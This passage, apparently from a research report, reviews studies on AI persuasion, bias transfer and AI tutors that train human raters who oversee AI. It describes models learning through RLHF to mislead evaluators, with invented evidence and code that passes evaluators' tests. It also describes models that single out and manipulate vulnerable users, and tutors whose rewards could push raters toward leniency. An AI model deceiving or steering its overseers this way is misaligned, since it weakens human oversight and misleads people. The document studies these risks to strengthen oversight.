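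Many real cases will be mixed. After a lesson, a rater might catch far more errors but also reject slightly more good work. Someone then has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters and test whether the changes are larger than chance would produce.

The criterion should also apply separately to each important kind of error. A tutor could make raters excellent at spotting wrong dates but never mention invented citations, which might be the error its developer's own model makes most often. Every lesson would be accurate and useful, and the raters' overall scores would improve. But the raters would still miss invented citations, and might check for them even less because they trusted their new method.

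## How strongly can an AI shift people's judgments, and would a tutor learn to?

About ten minutes of conversation with an AI can move people's political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the shift fades within a year. Training can also teach a model to win approval for wrong answers, even when its developers only wanted good answers. Whether a tutor would learn to move overseers' verdicts depends largely on what its developers reward.

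### How far a conversation moves people

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. People also became less likely to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

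*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The finding still looks sound. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data covering 2,044 people, which showed the same effect of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

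The effect also extends to other models and topics. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* (Rand) describes a similar result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories about recent events, and *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots could counter these while they were still emerging.

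The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The AI moved people's ratings by 9.4 points on average. Talking to it was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original shift.

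AI can also beat very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

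But the effect mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

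### Volume matters more than truth

In both political studies, the best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the persuader made. In the 2025 study, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and other psychological techniques were less effective, and some backfired. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

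When the models made more claims, more of them were false. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The combination of model, instructions and training that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points. Almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. A model that keeps adding supporting facts may run out of true ones. If so, a developer could forbid lying without making the AI much less persuasive, but the ban would not stop it from persuading people.

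Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed an AI to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions.

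The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still argued against the theories about as effectively, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

However, those 4.6 points should concern anyone designing a tutor. Only about 6% of the AI's claims in those conversations were clearly false, yet the AI made people more confident in theories, nearly all of which were false. The few false claims may have caused this. But a selection of true facts can also mislead, as in the lopsided lesson where every sentence with an exact date happened to be true.

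People are poor at noticing when an AI misleads them. In the 2026 political study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. In the conspiracy experiments, people gave the AI that argued for the theory 6.2 out of 10 for new information, compared with 5.1 for the one that argued against it. They also came away trusting AI more.

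### Errors that outlast the AI

The experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) are closer to a rater's work than studies of opinion change are, because participants judged a series of items. They looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. An AI gave correct advice on most pictures but was always wrong on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

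The task was easy enough that people working alone got only about 6% of those pictures wrong. People given the AI's advice got 35% wrong, and they still got 18% wrong after it was removed, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In another experiment, people got 37% wrong with the AI and 33% wrong after it was removed, so they hardly recovered.

The error also spread to new pictures. When the two colours were exactly equal, so that the rule gave no answer, people who had worked with the AI were more likely than others to choose the answer that matched its mistake. A tutor hopes that skills will transfer to new cases in this way, but here an error transferred, even though the AI gave no lesson and only labelled each picture.

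In the first of these two experiments, 58% of those who used the AI said afterwards that they had detected mistakes in its advice, and in the second almost 81% of all participants did. But people can know that an adviser makes mistakes without knowing which of their own habits came from it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute found that emphasising the AI's error rate, or giving a general warning about errors and bias, made people less likely to pick up its bias. Even so, warned people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

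Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias can pass from people to an AI and back. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on those answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

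New participants then did the task with this AI. They gave their own answer to each group of faces before seeing the AI's, so they could not copy it. At first they had no overall bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block with the AI, they chose it 61% of the time. People who saw another person's answers instead of the AI's showed no such drift.

The same loop could amplify bias in raters' verdicts. If raters are slightly too lenient, an AI trained on their verdicts could become much more lenient, and a tutor built on that AI could teach the next raters to be lenient too. The risk is greatest where people disagree most. Glickman and Sharot's AI reproduced a 3% bias without enlarging it when the labels were otherwise correct. When the labels were random apart from the same 3% bias, it classified every group of faces as more sad. Experts in *TASTE* often disagreed about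 research proposals, so a tutor that learned from such opinions could magnify any preference the experts shared.

The same process can improve people's judgment. In a second task, participants estimated what share of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate AI, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15.0. A biased AI pushed their estimates towards its own bias. Judged by the effect each AI had, both influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Raters asked whether a tutor has affected their judgment might therefore be less aware of its influence when the tutor is biased.

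These experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain after a month. Glickman and Sharot's participants were still seeing the AI's answers between their own judgments, and Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after the AI stopped. The tasks also gave people little reason to think about why the AI chose an answer, whereas a rater could ask a tutor to justify its answers.

### What happened when developers trained on approval

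For tutoring, an AI that learns to persuade by accident is more of a concern than one that persuades because someone told it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, is the clearest demonstration of a model learning this by accident. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more of some reward. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), that reward is usually a prediction of what human evaluators would approve.

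Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They did not ask either model to mislead anyone. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one that imitated people's judgments of whether an answer was right and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way.

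Paid evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more correct. After training with the first reward, evaluators approved 65% of wrong answers to questions, up from 41%. With the general reward, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

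When answering questions, the models learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. When writing programs, they made fewer of the common errors that people look for and wrote faulty code that still passed all the evaluators' tests. If a tutor taught raters to check dates, and the raters' approvals then trained the AI, the AI could learn to get its dates right and make its mistakes elsewhere, which would make the raters' new skill less and less useful.

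The models were small and are now old, and evaluators had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program. With more time, they might have caught some of the errors. But paid raters normally work under time limits, so the experiment is a reasonable model of paid rating.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that this kind of learning can be selective. They trained models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, only some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would hardly reveal the manipulation. A tutor with a detailed learner model could find the vulnerable raters much more easily, because its record of each person would already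 describe them.

Both studies are from 2024. Since then, Hackenburg and colleagues have trained a model on real people's changes of mind in 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. They then had an AI choose the most promising of at least 12 replies at every turn. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made the leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

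Training models on a measure of persuasion made them more persuasive, but the gains in this case were modest. A second method, training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. Training on persuasive examples therefore doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous persuader.

### Four things a developer could reward

None of these studies trained a tutor for overseers, but they give some idea of what different rewards would produce. The table compares four.

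| Reward for the tutor | An easy way to earn it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The rater enjoys or values the lesson | Praise the rater, agree with them and supply plenty of surprising facts | Confidence without skill |
| The rater approves more of the AI's outputs | Make typical errors look harmless and fluent answers look reliable | Steering |
| The rater is accurate while the tutor is helping | Give strong hints or the answer | Dependence |
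| The rater is accurate later, alone, on known-answer items | Teach checks that work on new items, or coach for the test | Skill, if the test is good |

Most commercial products measure satisfaction, but people in the conspiracy experiments gave higher marks for information to the AI that misled them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted, preferred and depended on AI more when it flattered them and took their side. Training a tutor on ratings would therefore do little to encourage it to tell raters about repeated mistakes, such as approving a false sentence about Marie Curie for the fourth time.

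A developer could indirectly reward a tutor for increasing approvals by keeping the lessons after which raters work faster or send less work back, even though no sensible developer would make that the tutor's stated purpose. The AI in Wen and colleagues' study had an easier route to approval because it argued for its own answers, which a tutor normally doesn't do. But a tutor can affect every verdict a rater makes afterward, not just one.

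Rewarding a tutor for how accurate people are with its help gives it no direct reason to mislead them, but it can raise their accuracy by supplying the correct answers itself. In the Turkish trial, a reward based on practice scores would have favoured the ordinary chatbot over the textbook, although the chatbot's students did worse on the exam.

Existing work on training tutors mostly tries to avoid this by also rewarding good teaching. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning to train a small tutor on conversations with simulated students. They rewarded the tutor both for guiding students without giving away the answer and for students solving the problem. The developers could adjust the balance between these two goals, but more of one meant less of the other. The tutor performed about as well as much larger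 models, including LearnLM.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to give replies that help students answer the next question correctly. The researchers collected several possible replies at each point in a conversation. One model predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct after each reply, and GPT-4o graded how well the reply followed principles of good teaching. They then trained the tutor to prefer the replies that scored better. The same kind of prediction was used to test the trained tutor, and it rated students significantly more likely to answer the next question correctly.

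A student can get the next answer right without learning, because the tutor can always ask an easier question. GPT-4o's grade discourages this, but the tutor is then only as good as GPT-4o's judgment of teaching. Both projects also relied on simulated students, which may be too easy to teach, as the *MisconceptDialogue* results suggested. The second paper calls for tests with real students.

Some evidence suggests that training tutors on outcomes is worthwhile. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that the strategies tutors used in mathematics conversations were highly indicative of how students did. This could partly be because tutors use different strategies with stronger students. But if strategy does affect learning, a tutor trained on outcomes could discover better strategies than its developers would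 have thought of. It could also discover better ways to persuade, if persuasion earns the reward.

Delayed accuracy without help is the only one of the four rewards that measures what a tutor for overseers is supposed to produce. Under this reward, the tutor has no incentive to give answers away, because it is absent when raters could use them. It also has no reason to make raters more lenient, provided the test penalises leniency.

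Developers could easily get that condition wrong if they take test items from ordinary work, where most outputs are good. Suppose a rater passes 80% of true sentences and 40% of false ones. On a test with 90 true sentences and 10 false ones, this rater would get 72 + 6 = 78 verdicts right. A tutor rewarded for the number of correct verdicts could raise the score to 90 by teaching the rater to pass everything. If the reward were instead the average of the rater's accuracy on true sentences and accuracy on false ones, the score would start at 70% and that lesson would lower it to 50%.

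The reward, a rater's score a month after the lesson, is also slow and noisy. A rater who gets 70% of 40 items right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 56 to 84%, so one person's score is very weak evidence of whether a lesson worked, let alone one sentence in it. Reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of such scores, so developers will be tempted to train on a prediction of the delayed score, and the tutor may then learn to raise the predicted score without raising the real one. It may be more practical to use delayed scores to choose between a few complete versions of a tutor, each tested on many raters.

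Even an excellent score covers only the errors in the test, so a tutor would get no credit for teaching raters about mistakes that no one had yet discovered. Those mistakes may matter most as AI systems improve.

### How much of this applies to raters?

Trained raters are probably harder to sway than people discussing politics. Raters can look up facts such as when Marie Curie won her physics prize, whereas a policy question has no agreed answer to check. They may also judge thousands of items and come across some that contradict a bad rule. The political experiments also made persuasion unusually easy, because people had agreed to a paid conversation that typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes.

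The conspiracy research also shows that an AI can shift people's judgments by informing them. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in the 2024 study as true and none as false, and people ended up with more accurate beliefs. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports another experiment, in which the effect did not depend on people knowing they were talking to an AI. This suggests that the arguments mattered more than any special trust in AI.

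A more accurate belief about one theory doesn't show that someone's judgment has improved, though. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people's belief in theories the conversation hadn't mentioned also shifted in whichever direction the AI had argued. People whose judgment had improved would have become more sceptical of false theories whichever side the AI took. The news chatbot that Rani and colleagues studied was also good at correcting people's verdicts but left them no better at judging new stories.

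Other differences make raters easier to influence. A rater has no attachment to a sentence they have just read, whereas most people have held their political views for years. A rater also expects a tutor to know more than they do and to be on their side. And if the tutor gives lessons every week, the fading of an effect from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months offers little protection.

Knowledge of the subject probably helps people resist persuasion, but the political experiments can't show how much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Those figures don't measure the AI's effect compared with no persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI as possible targets of persuasion, but they did not test any.

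In the 2025 study, telling the AI about someone's initial views, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, added surprisingly little to its effect, about 0.4 points. This is mildly reassuring about learner models, but a tutor's record would show which errors someone misses when checking facts, and age and politics reveal little about that.

Wen and colleagues' study is the best guide we have. Its evaluators were selected for relevant experience, did practice examples first and earned more for correct judgments, but their false approvals still rose by 18 to 24 points. Their situation was much closer to an overseer's than a conversation about tax policy is, and the effect was larger. However, they were judging persuasive answers rather than taking lessons, and none of these experiments measured whether the evaluators went on to judge other models' work more leniently.

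Corrections can reverse the effect of an AI's false claims. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. On average, participants ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second. But the researchers knew what the AI had said and which side it had argued for, and they corrected it within minutes. A rater who learned a bad rule from a tutor would get a correction only if someone else noticed the mistake.

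## Which ways of tutoring leave the verdict to the overseer?

Any tutor could teach a bad rule, whatever its design, but some designs give it much less influence over the verdict. In the most promising ones, the tutor teaches on practice items, asks for the overseer's verdict before showing any AI input, and comments on the reasons for that verdict without proposing another. The evidence for these designs comes mostly from studies of assistance and from other kinds of work, such as reviewing scientific papers and teaching children mathematics.

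### Practice away from live work

In this approach, the tutor explains, hints and corrects only while the rater practises on items with known answers, and it is off when the rater judges live ones. The separation matters because the same explanation can both teach a rater during practice and mislead them during live work, as Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations did.

The main drawback is that someone has to write and check the items, then replace them when a new model makes different errors. They have to check the explanations as well as the verdicts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations, with feedback after each of 20 practice trials. When the explanations were fully correct, the group's average rose above chance by the seventh trial. When they were 85%, 70% or 55% correct,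 the average never clearly rose above chance during practice, though the 85% group was doing slightly better than the other two by the end. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a tutor whose explanations are mostly right may teach much less than one whose explanations are always right.

### A first verdict without AI

A tutor or assistant can wait to give advice until the overseer has recorded a verdict. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this in radiology. People who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, and they took no longer overall. But they agreed less whether the AI was right or wrong, so going first made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

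Xu and colleagues noticed that on questions about long texts, people sometimes seemed to override correct AI suggestions because they had already made up their minds. But making a judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't remove its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's, and then made another. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's answer, and it influenced them more under time pressure.

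The best argument for having overseers go first may be that people with access to AI advice rarely admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions that the AI got wrong. People could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did, even when its advice appeared without their asking. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors helped, but people with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

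A rater's form should therefore include "can't tell" as an option and record the rater's answer before showing any AI input. In live work, the employer can also compare this first verdict with the final one to see how far each rater moves towards the AI's view. In practice sessions, answering first does little harm, because the rater then sees the correct answer, and one who sticks to a wrong verdict soon learns that it was wrong.

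### Questions instead of conclusions

A tutor can also turn what it knows into a question. For the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", it might ask, "Does your source give that year for that prize?" The rater still has to check the source and decide whether the sentence is correct.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested questions of this kind with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements significantly better with questions than with no feedback, and better than with ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. The questions also made people keener to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which reports 210 participants rather than 204.

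This is good evidence that questions can help more than conclusions while the questions are on screen. It is weaker evidence of learning, which would require people to judge new statements later without the questions. The gain was in recognising flawed statements, and people who had become suspicious of everything would show the same gain.

A tutor's questions can also steer raters. If the tutor asks about the year only when the year is wrong, raters will soon treat the question as a verdict. So the tutor has to ask similar questions about true sentences, which takes time and can be tedious. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that designs which make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but people rate them less favourably. A developer who chose between tutors by satisfaction scores would probably drop the one that asks these extra questions.

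### Comments on the reasons: the ICLR trial

The largest test of AI feedback to human evaluators took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. About four reviewers comment on and score each submitted paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers into thirds. An AI commented on all the reviews of papers in the first third, half the reviews in the second, and none in the last.

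The system, which made several calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, read the paper and the written review but never saw the scores. It looked for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it posted three or four private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to results for a Llama model in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer one.

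| Outcome | No AI feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback clearly led reviewers to revise. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. But these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the typical review. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length biased people's ratings of reviews.

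People can also adopt a suggestion without thinking harder. One reviewer complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The AI offered two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors, though the reviewer may have learned nothing.

The acceptance rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for papers with AI feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the number of papers, the true effect could range from a slight fall to a rise of about three points. The average score didn't change detectably. So the AI improved many reviews without a large effect on the decisions, though it may have pushed them slightly towards acceptance. The trial did not establish whether the conference chose better papers.

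By contrast, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates at the previous year's conference. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI that year, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, the finding fits the idea that an AI influences verdicts more when it helps write the review than when it comments on a finished one.

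For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers from 2025. One said they had made "some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, and some found the suggestions redundant or only about wording. Of those surveyed, 57% had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted people more interested in the feedback.

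This design requires raters to write at least a short reason for each verdict, because a tutor can't comment on the reasoning behind a bare "correct" or "incorrect". Writing reasons slows the work. The design may also push raters toward approval if the tutor questions only their objections, since rejecting an output then takes more work than approving it. The ICLR system, for example, mostly asked reviewers to make criticisms more specific. To avoid this bias, the tutor should question approvals as often as objections.

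### Several options and a free choice: Tutor CoPilot

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI that advised human tutors as they taught mathematics to children by text chat. The trial took place from March to May 2024 with a tutoring company, FEV Tutor, in a school district in the southern United States. The pupils had performed below grade level in mathematics, and the tutors often responded to mistakes by saying "Good job" or giving the answer.

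When a tutor pressed a button for advice, the AI read the ten most recent messages and proposed three replies, each with a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or a similar problem. The researchers had built the AI from recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about pupils' mistakes. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for another, choose from seven more strategies, or ignore the suggestions, and the pupil saw only what the tutor sent.

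The sample size differs between versions of the paper. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave it as 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, roughly the number the researchers and the district initially selected. The 2025 version counts only those who took part, 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the same numbers in its summary, *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. Both versions report the same main effects, based on 4,136 sessions.

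Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of a lesson before moving on.

| Tutors | Pupils passing, tutor without the AI | Pupils passing, tutor with access to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained the most. The gain is the effect of giving tutors access to the AI, which many seldom used. Wang and colleagues estimate that pupils were 14 percentage points more likely to pass when the tutor used it, which implies use in about three sessions in ten. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave generic encouragement less often. The AI cost about $20 per tutor per year. Access had no significant effect on pupils' end-of-year test scores, though most pupils had met these tutors only a few times.

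This is strong evidence that an AI can improve the work of less skilled people while leaving each decision to them. It doesn't show that several options work better than one, because the comparison group had no AI. It also doesn't show whether the tutors learned to ask better questions or just learned to press the button, because nobody took the AI away and measured how they taught without it. Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

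A list of options is riskier for overseers than it was for these tutors, because the strategies on a tutor's list could all be reasonable, while a list of verdicts usually contains one right answer and some wrong ones. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who chose from such a list caught fewer of the AI's errors than raters without it. A tutor for overseers could instead offer several ways to check a sentence, such as looking up the person, the prize or the year, and let the rater pick.

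### Help that shrinks

A tutor that gradually withdraws its support might begin with a worked example, later say only which part of a sentence to check, then ask a general question, and finally say nothing. Most of the argument for this approach comes from general research on learning. Grace Liu and colleagues found later losses mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints, but hints alone have had mixed results in trials with students. Wu and colleagues suggest delaying help, giving partial hints and prompting reflection, though they did not test these methods in their experiment.

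Another way to keep people doing the work themselves is to comment on how they use the AI. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised ten fraction problems with an AI assistant, and some received feedback intended to make them more aware of their own thinking. The feedback led them to pass less of the work to the AI. That is encouraging, but people can do more of the work themselves without learning from it.

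A rater's practice scores may fall as the tutor fades its help. A manager who sees only those scores could conclude that the lessons are failing and restore the help. Fading can also fail if raters get more hints whenever they answer badly, because a rater in a hurry then has a reason to answer badly. A tutor could require a written attempt before each hint and reduce its help only after the rater has succeeded with less.

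### Many small decisions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) instead has people guide an AI before it does the work. ("Steering" in the title means people directing a model.) Someone who wants a website but can't write a technical specification answers a series of small questions, mostly by choosing or ranking options. They can also answer "don't know" or "don't care." The AI adds each answer to a record of the person's preferences, revises its remaining questions, and finally writes the specification.

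The researchers tested this on 37 websites, using another AI to play the user, and scored each specification by the share of intended requirements it met. Compared with ordinary conversation, the system raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5 and from 0.36 to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One hired non-expert also used the system on ten cases, and the specifications fitted the requirements better as the person answered more questions.

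These results are about the document, and the study did not test whether anyone became better at judging specifications. The method is a form of assistance, and by simplifying every decision it may even give people less reason to learn how the parts fit together, though this is a guess.

Letting a person make small choices doesn't necessarily leave the important ones to them, because the AI decides which questions to ask and which options to offer. In one example, a user who was offered Alipay, Apple Pay or credit card chose Alipay, but the final specification included all three, plus WeChat Pay and payment on delivery. That may be sensible for a shop, but a rater who chose one verdict would not want the system to add others.

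Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it when the simulated user answered "don't care". Its average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, compared with 0.559 when they also rewarded it for meeting the intended requirements. The simulated user's interest in the questions was a weak substitute for checking the result, and a tutor trained on raters' interest would have the same problem.

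### Who should the tutor be?

An AI that teaches people to judge its own work has an incentive to make them lenient if their approvals train it. Using a different model as the tutor removes that direct incentive. The model under review can still supply examples of its errors for practice, as long as it has no access to the tutor's records.

I have to rely mostly on inference here, since the studies above did not compare separate tutors with self-interested ones.

 

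Even without access to the tutor's record, a model can still learn which errors get past raters if its developer trains it on their approvals, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the evaluators' tests. A tutor from the same developer may also share the model's blind spots, but an outside tutor may have less information about how the model tends to fail.

Using several tutors with different origins could help expose each tutor's blind spots. Suppose two tutors each explain five practice items in a hundred wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same item only once in 400 items, and their disagreements will reveal nearly all the other errors. If they learned from the same data and make the same errors, they will agree on all five, and the rater will be more confident in each mistake. Real models probably fall between these two cases.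 In Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini usually corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than unaided people did, so a tutor from another company won't necessarily catch the errors a rater would miss.

Showing every rater two tutors also doubles the reading, and the DeepMind raters gained little from seeing arguments for both sides. It may be better to give different raters different tutors. Each rater then has one lesson to follow, and a bad rule from one tutor affects only some verdicts, so other raters can outvote those who learned it.

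### What developers' rules say

The companies whose models are most likely to be used as tutors have published rules for how those models should treat people. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It may influence people through evidence and sound argument, but not through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve, as a rater in a training session clearly has.

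OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from steering users to advance the models' own agendas, including through selective emphasis. It also gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it to guide students without giving away answers. The tutor still offers guidance rather than the answer when a student tells it to ignore its instructions.

These rules would forbid a tutor from deliberately choosing the lopsided lesson, in which only true sentences have exact dates. They offer less protection if the pattern arises by accident, because the model would have no sign that it was steering anyone. They also describe only how the companies want their models to behave, so an employer would still need to check how a particular tutor affects its raters.

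### A sample session

The session below combines these designs for a rater who checks facts. A separate program holds the answers, so the tutor can't change them.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge alone | The rater judges eight sentences, four of them true, using a search tool without AI summaries. Each gets a verdict or "can't tell", a probability and a one-line reason. | Evidence that AI input pulls verdicts towards it and suppresses doubt |
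| 2. Answer a question | The tutor asks one question about each reason, whatever the verdict. | Evidence from Danry and colleagues that questions help on screen; inference that the habit lasts |
| 3. Keep or revise | The rater can change any verdict. The tutor proposes none. | Evidence from reviewers at ICLR; inference that raters respond in the same way |
| 4. See the answer | The program shows the correct verdict and its source. The tutor explains how the facts differ from what the rater wrote. | Evidence that marked answers and contrasts improve later choices, at least within minutes |
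| 5. Practise on close cases | The rater judges true and false sentences that look alike. | Inference from the theory of machine teaching |
| 6. Work with less help | The tutor's hints become more general and then stop. | Mostly inference |
| 7. Judge alone again | The rater judges eight new sentences on other subjects, half of them true. | Strong evidence that results with help are a poor guide to results without it |
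| 8. Return to live work | The tutor is off, and the model under review has no access to its records. | Inference |

Suppose that in the first step the rater judges the Curie sentence correct with a probability of 80%, and gives the reason "she won in 1911". The tutor asks whether the source names the prize she won that year. The rater looks again, finds that it was for chemistry, and changes the verdict. The program confirms the new verdict, and the tutor points out that the rater had checked the person and the year but not whether the year matched the prize.

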